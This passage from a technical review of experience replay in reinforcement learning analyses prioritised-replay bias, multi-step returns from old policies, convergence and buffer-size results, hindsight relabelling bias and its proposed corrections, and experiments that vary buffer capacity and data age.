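Full correction has a cost. With β = 1, the average update is the same as under uniform replay, so it no longer puts extra weight on the states and actions where the agent has most to learn. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof set out to keep that emphasis while removing the bias. They group together all the transitions in the buffer that share a state and an action, and split the probability of drawing transition i into two factors:

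P(i) = (group's priority ÷ total priority) × (priority of i ÷ group's priority)

The left-hand factor decides which state and action the agent trains on, and a table can tolerate any choice there. The right-hand factor decides which outcome of that action it sees. In a group of n transitions, each should have probability 1/n, but prioritised replay favours those with large errors. Without importance weights, the resulting bias in the group's average target is

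bias = Σ (priority of i ÷ group's priority − 1/n) × target of i

For the action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, the rewarded attempt has half of the group's priority when it should have a tenth. This biases the average target by (0.5 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.4, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5.

Their main remedy, SAMPLE, draws a transition by priority, then trains on one drawn uniformly from the group of stored transitions with the same state and action. Its importance weights depend only on the group, so they do not reintroduce the preference for surprising outcomes. The algebra is exact if the buffer, priorities and targets stay fixed during an update. SAMPLE recovers the outcome frequencies in the buffer, which may differ from those in the environment if the group is small.

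Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof tested SAMPLE in small environments with ten random seeds each. In one, the agent chose between a safe action that always gave a reward of 2 and a risky one that gave 100 with probability 0.01. Every method eventually learned to choose the safe action, but the average evaluation return over training was 1.59 with ordinary prioritised replay and 1.97 with SAMPLE and uniform replay. In a slippery grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a penalty of 300 for falling into a hole, agents with prioritised replay reached the goal in 62% of evaluations late in training, compared with 87% for SAMPLE and 86% for uniform replay.

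Tuning eliminated some of these gaps. With α = 0.6, SAMPLE's advantage in the choice between safe and risky actions was 0.954 when β stayed at 0.4 and disappeared when β was 1. Results in the grid varied too much between seeds to be conclusive, and at α = 1 SAMPLE had lower average returns than ordinary prioritised replay.

The method is harder to apply to images, because the same screen rarely appears twice. For five simplified Atari games, the experimenters used a separately trained network to sort similar screens into groups. During training they reduced 2% of the positive rewards by 30 and raised the others slightly, which left the average reward unchanged. Prioritised replay did very badly in four of the games. In Freeway, its average return over training was 1.8, compared with 38.6 for SAMPLE and 49.1 for uniform replay. In Breakout, SAMPLE and prioritised replay did not differ clearly.

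The results in these games support the explanation of what goes wrong in prioritised replay, since changing only the choice of outcome recovered most of the lost performance. They give less support for using SAMPLE instead of uniform replay, because uniform replay did better in Freeway and the other four games showed no clear difference. The learning rates also came from the unaltered games, so the comparison partly measures how well each method's learning rate carries over to noisier rewards.

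### Multi-step returns from older policies

A multi-step return with n recorded rewards, called an n-step return, has the form

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · max Q(sₙ, ·)

Using more recorded rewards makes errors in the current estimates matter less. If the estimate for the state where the return bootstraps is 5 too high and γ = 0.9, a one-step target is 4.5 too high, but a five-step return is only about 3 too high. However, the rewards after r₀ depend on later actions, which an older policy may have chosen.

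Suppose a door leads into a hall where turning left earns 0, turning right earns 10, and either turn ends the episode. An early version of the agent always turned left, while the current one turns right. With γ = 0.9, going through the door is now worth 9. A one-step target based on an old transition gives 9 because it uses the current estimate of the hall's value. A two-step return from the same old episode gives 0 because it includes the left turn. If 70% of the stored visits come from the early policy and the rest from the current one, the average two-step return is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7.

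An agent that could earn 5 elsewhere would then avoid the door, even though it has learned which way to turn inside. It would also rarely visit the hall again, so the misleading episodes would dominate its estimate until the buffer overwrote them.

Old multi-step returns tend to underestimate the value of actions when the policy has improved since the data was collected. If the estimates used for bootstrapping are exactly right for the best possible policy, the expected n-step return is the value of taking the first action, following the older policy for the next n − 1 actions and then acting optimally. That cannot be more than the value of acting optimally after the first action. If the policy has become worse, old returns can instead overstate what the current agent would earn. Random exploration causes a similar error even in fresh data, because the recorded rewards include the results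 of random actions.

The agent can avoid this error by ending the return at the first recorded action that its current policy would not take. In the example, the old two-step returns then become one-step targets. The agent can also weight each return by the probability of its later actions under the current policy divided by their probability under the older one. This is correct on average but can be very noisy, because the ratios for successive steps multiply. Suppose the current policy is deterministic and the older one chose the same action half the time. Only one in 1,024 sequences of ten later actions would match, and it would have a weight of 1,024 while the others had a weight of 0. A buffer with a few hundred such sequences would probably contain no match. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization*, note that such weights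 can have large or even infinite variance when episodes are long.

### Convergence with uniform replay

Tabular Q-learning with one-step targets can still learn the right values when it uses replay. *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* proves that, with high probability, every entry in the table comes within any chosen distance of its optimal value after enough updates. The proof assumes bounded rewards, uniform sampling, a learning rate of 1/n for the nth update of an entry, and a buffer that never discards anything. It also assumes that the agent repeatedly visits every action in every state within a fixed number of updates.

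Without that last condition, the agent's own choices can make its data unrepresentative. Suppose an action pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the agent tries it a second time only if the first attempt paid +1. The recorded average is then −1 with probability 1/2, and 0 or +1 with probability 1/4 each. Its expected value is −0.25, although the action is worth 0. Replaying those records uniformly preserves the error, but repeated visits to every action correct it.

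The theorem also limits how much the agent can rely on replay. Its bound on the number of updates contains a coverage constant c, which can be at most K ÷ (M + K) for an agent that makes M replay updates after every K real steps. With one replay update per real step, c is at most 0.5, and with nine it is at most 0.1. The bound grows very steeply as c falls. With γ = 0.9, even a modest accuracy target raises 1/c to the 20th power, so reducing c from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by at least 95 trillion. This increase shows only that this proof method depends on a steady supply of new experience, and it doesn't predict real training times.

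Experiments in two 20-by-20 grid worlds showed a much milder version of the same effect. With more replay, the values took more updates in total to converge but fewer real steps. A further test compared two agents that each made 750,000 updates, 250,000 of them from replay. The agent that replayed little at first and more as its buffer filled did better than the one that replayed at a constant rate. This fits the theory, because the averages in a buffer are least reliable when it holds few samples.

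The same paper describes a case in which replay reduces the error. A single, rarely used passage connects two regions of an almost deterministic environment, and rewards in each region affect the values in the other. An agent without replay may cross only once or twice. Each crossing updates the value at the passage, but that information spreads back through the table one state at a time, which takes many more visits. The paper proves that, with probability at least one half, some value is still far from correct when training without replay ends. With probability at least one half, replay after the same run can bring all the values close to correct, because the buffer already contains a crossing. The proof assumes that replay samples crossings about as often as they really occur, but one or two examples are too few to estimate that frequency reliably.

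### Buffer size when the policy stays fixed

A real buffer has limited capacity. *Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay* (Lim and Lee, 2023) studies a buffer that holds only the N most recent transitions. The agent follows a fixed policy and estimates the value of each state under that policy, using random batches of L transitions and a constant learning rate.

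Successive transitions resemble each other, so a short stretch of experience may poorly represent the states the policy visits over time. Lim and Lee prove that the expected error falls towards a remaining level whose bound shrinks as the buffer and the batches grow. One term in the bound is proportional to 1/√(buffer size) and another to 1/√(batch size), and the typical error is at most the square root of their sum. Where the buffer term dominates, halving the bound on the error takes a buffer 16 times as large.

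The result applies to values stored in a table, with bounded rewards, and it requires the environment's state to become nearly independent of the starting point after enough steps. The bound on the final estimates also assumes that the agent starts from the long-run distribution of states. Because the policy never changes, an old transition is as relevant as a new one, and the only reason to discard it is to save memory. The theorem therefore does not show that a larger buffer helps an agent whose policy is changing. It also does not cover the max over actions, off-policy data or neural networks.

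*The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zou, 2017) shows that a larger buffer can slow learning even in a very simple task. The agent moves along a line in steps of 0.01, and its reward is a linear function of its position. It learns two parameters, a slope and an intercept, which can represent the true values exactly. Liu and Zou replace the individual updates with a differential equation and solve it, and the predicted learning curves closely match simulations.

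After 1,000 steps with batches of 10, a buffer of about 250 transitions gave the smallest total error in the two parameters, the slope and the intercept. Both smaller and larger buffers did worse. With batches of 40, larger buffers were always better. A small buffer contains only neighbouring positions, which makes it hard to separate the slope from the intercept, so updates can push one of them past its true value or in the wrong direction. Enlarging the buffer reduces this problem, but it also changes the size of the average update and can slow progress. Prioritised replay made the overshooting worse in small buffers and sped up learning in large ones.

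This task has no chance events, so prioritisation cannot favour lucky outcomes, and the errors arise because the agent has not finished learning. Liu and Zou therefore show that buffer size can affect learning speed without causing lasting bias. They do not show which size is best in a larger problem.

### Policy age and replayed policy gradients

Zheng and colleagues analyse replay for an agent whose policy changes, but their theorem concerns policy gradients rather than Q-values. A policy gradient is the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters to raise the expected return. The agent estimates it by averaging over sampled states and actions, which should come from the current policy.

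To reuse an older sample, the agent weights it by the probability of the recorded action under the current policy divided by that action's probability under the older policy. This corrects for how often each policy takes the action in a given state, but not for how often it reaches that state. Suppose an older policy spent 80% of its time in one room and the current policy spends 20% there. After the correction, 80% of the old samples still come from that room, so the estimated gradient gives the room too much influence.

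The theorem limits how large the resulting bias can be. If the learning rate at iteration k falls in proportion to 1/kʳ, with r between 0 and 1, and the buffer holds data from the last B policies, the main replay term in the bound is roughly proportional to

B ÷ (k − B)ʳ

The bound rises with the number of policies in the buffer, because the oldest ones differ more from the current policy. It falls as training continues, because smaller updates make successive policies more alike. With r = 0.5 and B = 100, the term is about 1 at iteration 10,000 and about 0.1 at iteration 1,000,000.

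For a buffer of constant size, the bound therefore shrinks to zero. If B grows, the bound vanishes only if B grows more slowly than kʳ. Zheng and colleagues state that the bias also vanishes if B grows in proportion to kʳ, but their formula does not support this. With r = 0.5 and B = √k, the term stays close to 1 however long training lasts.

The proof assumes bounded rewards, a policy that changes smoothly with its parameters, and an environment in which the influence of the starting state fades quickly. It also uses the exact advantage of each action (how much better the action is than the policy's average), so it leaves out errors in a learned critic. Because the result is an upper bound, it does not prove that the actual bias rises with every policy added to the buffer. Reusing old samples can also make the gradient estimate less noisy, especially if their errors are only weakly correlated.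 The most accurate gradient may therefore come from a buffer that adds some bias but reduces noise.

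## What theory shows about hindsight relabelling

Hindsight bias makes an action with random outcomes look more likely to reach a goal than it is, because the agent relabels the attempts that reached the goal and leaves out those that missed it.

### A risky jump and a safe route

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal G and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. A risky jump reaches G in one step with probability p = 0.25 and otherwise strands the agent in a pit. Either result ends the episode. A safe route always reaches G on the sixth step, so it is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The jump is worth 0.25, so the agent should take the safe route.

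Every episode commands G. The agent stores each jump once with that goal and k more times with goals from later in the episode. Because the jump ends the episode, the only goal available for relabelling is the place where the agent landed. A successful jump therefore adds k + 1 records of a jump that reached G. A failed jump adds only one record of a failure to reach G, because its k relabelled copies have the pit as their goal. Among all the jumps stored with goal G, the share of successes is

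p(k + 1) ÷ [p(k + 1) + (1 − p)] = p(k + 1) ÷ (1 + kp)

A successful jump earns its reward of 1 immediately, so this share is also the value that Q-learning settles on.

| Relabelled goals per original (k) | Learned value of the jump | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | safe route |
| 1 | 0.40 | safe route |
| 3 | 0.57 | safe route |
| 4 | 0.625 | jump |
| 8 | 0.75 | jump |

With the usual setting of k = 4, the agent chooses a jump worth 0.25 over a route worth 0.59, no matter how many episodes it collects.

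The error grows if the agent pursues many different goals. Suppose G is the goal in only one episode in ten, but the agent jumps equally often whatever its goal. Successful jumps still produce records relabelled with goal G, but far fewer failed jumps had G as their original goal. With k = 4, the learned value rises from 0.625 to 0.93.

Relabelling also distorts the value of jumping when the pit is the goal. If G is the commanded goal in every episode, the only jumps stored with the pit as their goal are those that landed there, so the agent's estimates imply a 100% chance of reaching the pit. With k = 4, they also imply a 62.5% chance of reaching G. These chances add up to 162.5%, although a single jump can't reach both places.

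### The general formula

A relabelled goal is evidence about what happened after the action. If a relabelled jump has G as its goal, the jump must have succeeded. Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, derive the resulting bias in their Proposition 1. In simplified notation, Bayes' rule gives

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s, a, s′) ÷ P(g | s, a)

The terms have the following meanings:

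- P(s′ | s, a, g) is how often the next state s′ follows the action among training samples with goal g.
- P(s′ | s, a) is how often s′ really follows the action. A correct target averages over next states with these probabilities.
- P(g | s, a, s′) is the chance that a training sample has goal g if the action led to s′. It is high for states from which the agent often went on to reach g.
- P(g | s, a) is the same chance averaged over all the next states the action can lead to.

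For the jump with k = 4, every sample of a success has goal G, but only one in five samples of a failure does. The overall chance that a sample has goal G is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. Among samples with goal G, successes appear at 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times their true frequency, and failures at 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 times theirs. The apparent chance of success is 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625, as before.

Hindsight relabelling is a form of outcome-dependent sampling. For a given goal, each outcome is weighted by the chance that relabelling selects that goal after it, so Q-learning averages its targets over distorted outcome frequencies. Original goals do not cause this problem because the agent receives them before it acts, so the result of the action cannot influence them.

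The errors can compound when success requires several lucky results. Suppose the agent must make two jumps in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, without discounting. The true value of the first jump is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With k = 4, the second jump appears to succeed 83% of the time. Relabelling assigns G to the first jump only if both jumps succeeded, and then to only half of the copies on average, because the other half receive the landing place between the jumps as their goal. The first jump therefore appears to succeed 67% of the time. Its learned value is 0.67 × 0.83 = 0.56, more than twice the true value.

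Expectile regression, which some offline algorithms use, can cause the same kind of optimism as relabelling. Its loss penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so it can favour lucky outcomes.

### The freeze action

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that hindsight relabelling causes overestimation in a broad family of tasks. They take any task with a finite number of states and a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends at its goal, then add a "freeze" action that moves the agent to a random state and keeps it there forever.

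The first theorem concerns an agent that stores its values in a table. If hindsight replay converges, it overestimates the value of the freeze action for every goal and in every state where the agent is not yet frozen. The proof requires that the agent sometimes tries every action and can reach every state, whatever its goal.

Once frozen, the agent stays in one state, so any goal chosen from the rest of the episode must be that state. The freeze action therefore reaches the goal in every such record.

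Suppose there are 100 states, γ = 0.9 and 80% of the training samples are relabelled. The agent receives every goal equally often and freezes equally often under each. If it lands on its goal, it earns a reward of 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9. This happens 1 time in 100, so the true value of freezing is 0.09. But among the freeze samples with a given goal, all of the relabelled 80% reached it, as did 1% of the others. Freezing therefore appears to succeed 80.2% of the time, and its learned value is about 7.2.

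If the agent could instead walk to a goal four steps away and stay there, walking would be worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.6, so it would choose to freeze. It would still walk to a goal three steps away, because that is worth 7.3. Blier and Ollivier write that hindsight replay will learn to always select the freeze action, but their theorem shows only that the action's value is too high, and whether the agent chooses it also depends on the alternatives.

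### Why deterministic tasks escape the bias

Blier and Ollivier's second theorem explains why hindsight replay can still work well on many robot tasks. In a deterministic task, the state and action determine the next state, so the relabelled goal adds no information about it and the ratio in the formula is always 1.

On average, each hindsight update provably moves the estimates towards the correct Q-learning target. If the number of states is finite and the values are stored in a table, learning can settle only on the correct values. The theorem assumes that the agent sometimes tries every action and can get from any state to any other, which ensures that training covers every combination of state, action and goal. The formal version also requires the next state to change continuously with the current state and action. Any finite task meets this condition, but a task in which objects suddenly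 come into contact may not.

Relabelling still changes the mix of states, actions and goals in the training data, and this mix shifts as the agent's exploration changes. An unbiased target therefore doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn accurate values.

The task must also be deterministic given what the agent observes. Suppose a robot sees where a box is but not how fast it is sliding. The same push from the same observed position could then have different results, and a relabelled goal would provide evidence about the hidden speed. FetchReach, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves its hand to a target, includes both positions and velocities in its observations. Blier and Ollivier classify the task as fully observable and deterministic.

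Their proof also suggests a simple way to avoid the bias in tasks with chance events. Each transition can be relabelled only with the goal that the agent had already achieved before acting, because the result of the action cannot affect this choice. But the agent learns nothing from this relabelling about how to reach a goal from elsewhere, and Blier and Ollivier point out that it does not solve the problem of rare rewards.

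### Separating the commanded goal from the rewarded goal

In an ordinary hindsight buffer, a relabelled transition keeps no record of the goal that the agent was originally pursuing. Schramm and colleagues consider a Q-function that takes both goals as inputs:

Q(s, a, commanded goal, reward goal)

The commanded goal determines how the agent acts, and the reward goal determines what earns the reward. The two are the same in an original transition, and relabelling changes only the reward goal. Blier and Ollivier also separate the two goals in a method that learns how often an agent pursuing one goal reaches another.

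According to a corollary in *USHER*, conditioning on both the goal the agent pursues and the goal that earns its reward removes hindsight bias when the two are the same. This case matters because the two goals are the same when the agent acts.

The result depends on the goals being continuous, such as positions measured in real numbers. The chance that a robot lands on exactly the coordinates it was told to reach is then zero, so a relabelled reward goal almost never equals the commanded goal. The samples in which the two goals match are therefore all originals. Their goals were fixed before the outcome, so the average target is correct.

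This reasoning doesn't cover the risky jump to G, because G is a single discrete goal. A successful jump produces relabelled copies in which the commanded and reward goals are both G, while the copies of a failed jump have the pit as their reward goal, so the learned value remains 0.625 even with two goal inputs. The agent could avoid this by discarding relabelled copies whose new goal equals the commanded one.

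Even with continuous goals, a neural network can carry the bias over from nearby pairs of goals. Suppose a robot arm tries to move an object to a position 30.0 cm along a table, and the object stops at 30.1 cm. The relabelled transition has a commanded goal of 30.0 and a reward goal of 30.1. A smooth network gives this pair nearly the same value as the pair (30.0, 30.0), so the relabelled samples, which still favour lucky outcomes, influence the value the agent uses.

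This generalisation also makes relabelling useful. If the agent kept a separate table entry for every pair of goals, relabelled transitions would never update the entries in which the two goals coincide. The agent would avoid hindsight bias, but hindsight would not improve its choice of actions.

### Correcting the outcome frequencies with importance weights

Schramm and colleagues' algorithm, also called USHER, uses importance weights to correct the bias. A weight that undoes the distortion is the inverse of the ratio in the formula:

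weight = P(g | s, a) ÷ P(g | s, a, s′)

For the jump with k = 4, this is 0.4 ÷ 1 = 0.4 for a success and 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 for a failure. In the unweighted samples, 62.5% are successes and 37.5% are failures, so the weighted value is

(0.625 × 0.4) ÷ (0.625 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 2) = 0.25

The weights must account for the mixture of original and relabelled goals. If the agent trained only on relabelled transitions, no failed jump would have G as its goal. The denominator of a failure's weight would then be zero, and reweighting the successes could not restore the missing failures. The original transitions keep some failures in the sample and, in this example, limit every weight to at most k + 1.

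In a task with few states, the agent could estimate these probabilities by counting. With continuous positions, it has to learn a model of the probabilities, which adds computation and another source of error. Schramm and colleagues call their method asymptotically unbiased, meaning that the bias disappears only in the limit of infinite training.

They also clip the weights, because a few very large weights can make the updates noisy. Clipping can restore some of the bias. If the upper limit in the jump example were 1.5, the weight of a failure would fall from 2 to 1.5 and the learned value would be 0.31 instead of 0.25. The agent would still choose the safe route, but the learned value would stay too high however much data it collected.

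### Infinitely sparse rewards

Blier and Ollivier avoid hindsight bias by choosing goals independently of the action's outcome, but such goals rarely produce a reward. In a noisy task with six dimensions, the chance of landing within ε of a given goal is proportional to ε⁶, so halving ε makes success 64 times rarer.

Their solution is to calculate the average contribution of the reward instead of waiting for the agent to encounter it. Every state achieves some goal, so each transition can supply the reward for the goal achieved in its starting state. The method, δ-DQN, makes two changes after each transition. With a finite set of goals and a table of values q, they are:

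1. It raises q(s, a, achieved goal) by the learning rate α.
2. It draws another goal g independently and moves q(s, a, g) a fraction α of the way towards γ · max q(s′, ·, g), with no reward in the target.

The first change always raises a value, and the second usually lowers the value of a goal the agent has already reached. The two changes cancel on average when the values are correct. Suppose there are 100 equally likely goals, γ = 0.9, and the agent can stay at its goal and earn 1 at every step. The usual Q-value is 10, but this method learns a value 100 times larger, q = 1,000. After each transition, the first change raises q by α. The second change applies to this goal one time in 100, and then lowers q by α × (1,000 − 900) = 100α. Its average effect is therefore −α, which cancels the increase.

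For any one goal, the same factor scales all values, so the ranking of actions is correct. With continuous goals, q becomes a probability density and the reward becomes a spike at the achieved goal. Blier and Ollivier prove that the average update remains unbiased even in tasks with chance events.

The updates have higher variance than those of hindsight replay. An independently drawn goal is often largely unrelated to the agent's current position, so values spread slowly from one state to the next. The network must also represent very high values near a goal and very low ones elsewhere. Goals more closely related to the current state might help, but Blier and Ollivier see no obvious way to choose them without reintroducing hindsight bias.

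They compared the methods over five random seeds on a continuous version of the bit-flipping task, in which the agent shifts one coordinate at a time and random noise disturbs each move. With four coordinates and a freeze action, hindsight replay failed to learn, while δ-DQN and ordinary goal-conditioned Q-learning succeeded. With six coordinates and no freeze action, ordinary Q-learning failed because rewards were too rare. Where hindsight replay could learn, it was the most efficient of the three methods.

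The unbiased methods did not extend well to harder tasks. Both δ-DQN and a related policy-gradient method failed with more than 15 coordinates, while hindsight replay still learned. They also failed on FetchPush, in which a simulated robot arm pushes a cube to a target. The arm often reached and moved the cube by chance, so Blier and Ollivier do not attribute the failure to poor exploration. In these cases, noisy updates hurt learning more than unbiased targets helped it.

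### The dispute over trajectory likelihoods

In *Addressing Hindsight Bias in Multigoal Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2023) also argue that hindsight replay biases what the agent learns, because replacing a goal changes the likelihood of the transitions and trajectories used in training. Their algorithm, BHER, corrects for this change, and they report that it outperformed several other methods on difficult robot tasks.

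Schramm and colleagues dispute the derivation, which had been online since 2021. Bai and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

A new goal changes how likely the agent is to take each action, but not how the environment responds. If a correction divides a trajectory's likelihood under the new goal by its likelihood under the old one, the environment's probabilities cancel and only the policy's remain.

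Such a ratio cannot remove the bias in the jump example. If the agent is equally likely to jump whether its goal is G or the pit, the ratio is 1 for every jump and the learned value stays at 0.625. To correct this, the weights must also reflect how the outcome affected the choice of relabelled goal. Better scores on robot tasks cannot show whether a method does this, because they may come from a change in the actions the agent trains on.

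### ARCHER's account of hindsight bias

Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, use "hindsight bias" for a different mismatch. The term comes from psychology, where it describes people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. They argue that hindsight replay wrongly assumes the agent would have taken the same action if the relabelled goal had been its real one. In their view, this overestimates the action's probability, and the uncertainty grows over the rest of the episode.

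Lanka and Wu are right that the policy would probably have acted differently for the relabelled goal. As with other off-policy data, this does not bias a one-step target, because the target in their training equation bootstraps from the action the agent would take next for that goal. The mismatch therefore affects only how often the agent trains on each action.

Hindsight relabelling can bias multi-step returns because the agent was pursuing a different goal when it acted. Suppose an action brings the agent next to the relabelled goal, but the agent is heading elsewhere and takes five more steps to arrive. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, the recorded return is 0.59. An agent pursuing the relabelled goal could have arrived one step later, for a return of 0.9. An agent trained on one-step targets can learn the higher value, but a six-step return includes the detour. *Bias-reduced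 Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this off-policy bias, which can occur even in deterministic tasks.

As a remedy, ARCHER makes hindsight rewards larger than real ones. It multiplies the rewards of original transitions by λᵣ and those of relabelled transitions by λₕ. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, λₕ must be larger than λᵣ. If a failed step earns −1 and a success 0, λₕ must be smaller than λᵣ, so that the hindsight penalties are milder. Lanka and Wu hope that this will raise the values of the actions in relabelled transitions and so make the policy more likely to take them.

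With rewards of 0 and 1, these multipliers cannot correct the agent's choice between the jump and the safe route. The values of both options depend on the same final reward, which is now a mixture of λᵣ and λₕ. With λᵣ = 0.5, λₕ = 2 and k = 4, the average reward for a success is (0.5 + 4 × 2) ÷ 5 = 1.7. Both learned values grow by this factor, from 0.625 to 1.06 for the jump and from 0.59 to 1.00 for the safe route, so the agent still jumps.

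The result is different with rewards of −1 and 0. Suppose a stranded agent receives −1 at every step forever, so a failed jump is worth −10. The jump's true value is −7.5 and the safe route's is −4.1. With ordinary hindsight replay and k = 4, the agent learns a value of −3.75 for the jump and therefore chooses it. With λᵣ = 2 and λₕ = 1, the learned values become −7.5 for the jump and −6.1 for the safe route, so the agent correctly chooses the safe route. Failed jumps have G as their goal only in original transitions, so doubling the real penalties gives these failures more weight.

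This offsets only part of the bias. The table shows the success probability above which the agent prefers the jump to the safe route. The calculation assumes that k = 4 and that every episode commands G and contains either a jump or the complete safe route.

| Method and rewards | Agent jumps if p is above |
|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.59 |
| Ordinary hindsight replay, either reward scheme | 0.22 |
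| ARCHER, rewards 0 and 1, any positive multipliers | 0.22 |
| ARCHER, rewards −1 and 0, λᵣ = 2 and λₕ = 1 | 0.31 |
| ARCHER, rewards −1 and 0, λᵣ = 2 and λₕ = 0.5 | 0.37 |

Even if λₕ were 0, the threshold would reach only 0.44. The multipliers also create a new error, because two transitions with the same state, action, goal and outcome can now have different rewards. They do not correct the mismatch Lanka and Wu describe, because a one-step target needs no such correction and a multi-step return would still include the recorded detour.

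Lanka and Wu report faster learning with larger hindsight rewards on two simulated robot tasks. The starting positions and targets were random, but the physics appears to have been deterministic. If so, Blier and Ollivier's second theorem suggests that the improvement did not come from correcting biased outcome frequencies. It may have come from reinforcing actions that had reached some goal more strongly. Lanka and Wu leave a more rigorous theory of hindsight bias to future work.

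## Experiments that vary the size, age and reuse of a live buffer

An agent with a live buffer keeps adding its own experience to the buffer while it trains. Changing the buffer changes what the agent learns, which changes how it acts and what it records next. Its score can therefore rise even if its Q-values become no more accurate, for instance because it explores better. Most researchers who have varied live buffers measured only scores. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) also reports its agents' Q-values, and *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) compares some of its agents' estimates with actual returns.

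### Small and large buffers

Once a buffer is full, its size does not affect how many times, on average, the agent uses each transition. Suppose an agent draws ten transitions per step from a buffer of m transitions. Each transition stays in the buffer for m steps and has a 1/m chance of being drawn each time, so the agent uses it ten times on average, whether m is 100 or a million. A larger buffer spreads those uses over more steps.

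Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, argued that this delay can slow learning. With one draw per step, the chance that the agent uses a new transition within the next 100 steps is 63% for a buffer of 100, but 0.1% for a buffer of 100,000. If the transition is rare and important, the agent keeps acting and collecting data without having learned from it.

The experiments used buffers of 100 to a million transitions, with batches of ten, on a grid with walls, a simulated lunar landing and the Atari game Pong. Other agents trained without a buffer, using each transition once and then discarding it.

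| Task and type of estimate | Buffer that worked well | Buffers of 100,000 and a million | No buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, lookup table | 100 | Learned more slowly | Solved the task in about 1,000 episodes |
| Grid, neural network | 10,000 | Did not find the best solution | Learned nothing |
| Lunar landing, neural network | 1,000 | Did not solve the task | Came close to the best agent |

In the grid, a neural network with a buffer of 100 also learned nothing. Zhang and Sutton attribute this to the network overfitting to a short run of similar transitions and forgetting what it learned before. A lookup table does not have this problem. Results in Pong were similar to the neural network's results in the grid.

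Their remedy, combined experience replay, builds each batch from nine transitions drawn from the buffer plus the newest one. With this change, lookup-table agents in the grid learned at similar speeds whatever their buffer size. It also helped neural networks with large buffers in the grid and the lunar landing, but made little difference in Pong.

Combined replay keeps the same buffer and mainly changes how soon the agent uses each transition, so its success suggests that delay was part of the problem. This result does not show that large buffers led to wrong values, because Zhang and Sutton plotted only episode returns. In theory, when the agent uses a lookup table and one-step targets, uniform replay affects how fast it learns but not the values it eventually reaches.

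### Capacity and the age of the data

A larger buffer holds more transitions, but it also holds older ones. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, varied the two separately. They measured age as the number of gradient updates since the agent collected a transition, which gives the relation

replay ratio = age of the oldest transition ÷ capacity

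In the usual Atari settings, the buffer holds one million transitions and the agent makes one update every four steps. The oldest transition in a full buffer is therefore 250,000 updates old, and the replay ratio is 0.25. To fill a buffer of the same capacity with younger data, the agent must collect more transitions between updates, which lowers the replay ratio.

Fedus and colleagues trained Rainbow, a descendant of DQN that uses prioritised replay and three-step returns, on 14 Atari games with three seeds each. The table shows the median change in score compared with the usual settings. They left out two combinations that would have required too much play.

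| Capacity | Oldest transition 25,000 updates old | 250,000 | 2.5 million | 25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −31.9% | −70.0% | −78.1% | −74.9% |
| 316,000 | +12.4% | −57.4% | −73.9% | −76.6% |
| 1 million | +16.9% | 0 | −56.8% | −77.4% |
| 3.2 million | – | +13.0% | −16.7% | −72.1% |
| 10 million | – | +18.3% | +28.7% | −54.6% |

Scores mostly rose with capacity and fell with age. But at a capacity of ten million, reducing the age from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates lowered the median gain from 28.7% to 18.3%, because scores fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are very rare. Agents that trained only on recent data did not seem to find those rewards.

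Every agent in the grid made the same number of gradient updates, so agents with a lower replay ratio played for longer. With a capacity of ten million and an age of 250,000, the ratio is 0.025, which means ten times as much play as usual. Some of the apparent benefit of younger data or a larger buffer may therefore come from the extra experience.

Comparing agents with the same ratio avoids this problem. At the usual ratio of 0.25, the change in score was −31.9% with a capacity of 100,000, zero with one million and +28.7% with ten million, even though the oldest transition was a hundred times older in the largest buffer than in the smallest. At a ratio of 2.5, all scores were far below the usual level, and increasing the capacity from one million to ten million only improved the change from −56.8% to −54.6%.

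The effect also depended on the algorithm. At a fixed replay ratio, raising the buffer capacity from one million to ten million changed DQN's score by only 0.1%. By contrast, Zhang and Sutton found that very large buffers were harmful, though their tasks were much smaller and their training runs much shorter.

### Recency, volume and entropy

Many agents now collect data from hundreds of simulated robots at once, or learn many tasks together, and make few updates for each new transition. Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, examined which transitions such agents should replay. They describe any replay scheme by three quantities:

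- Expected recency is the average position of the sampled transitions in the buffer, from 0 for the oldest to 1 for the newest. Uniform sampling gives 0.5.
- Replay volume is the number of transitions the agent replays per environment step. It equals the replay ratio times the batch size.
- Sampling entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its draws over the buffer. It is highest for uniform sampling.

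To raise recency without losing much entropy, they used a sampler whose probabilities double with each tenth of the buffer from oldest to newest. The newest transition is about 1,000 times as likely to be drawn as the oldest, and expected recency is 0.86. Drawing uniformly from only the latest 288,000 of a million transitions gives the same recency. But the smooth sampler still occasionally draws old transitions, so it has the same entropy as uniform sampling from a window about a third larger.

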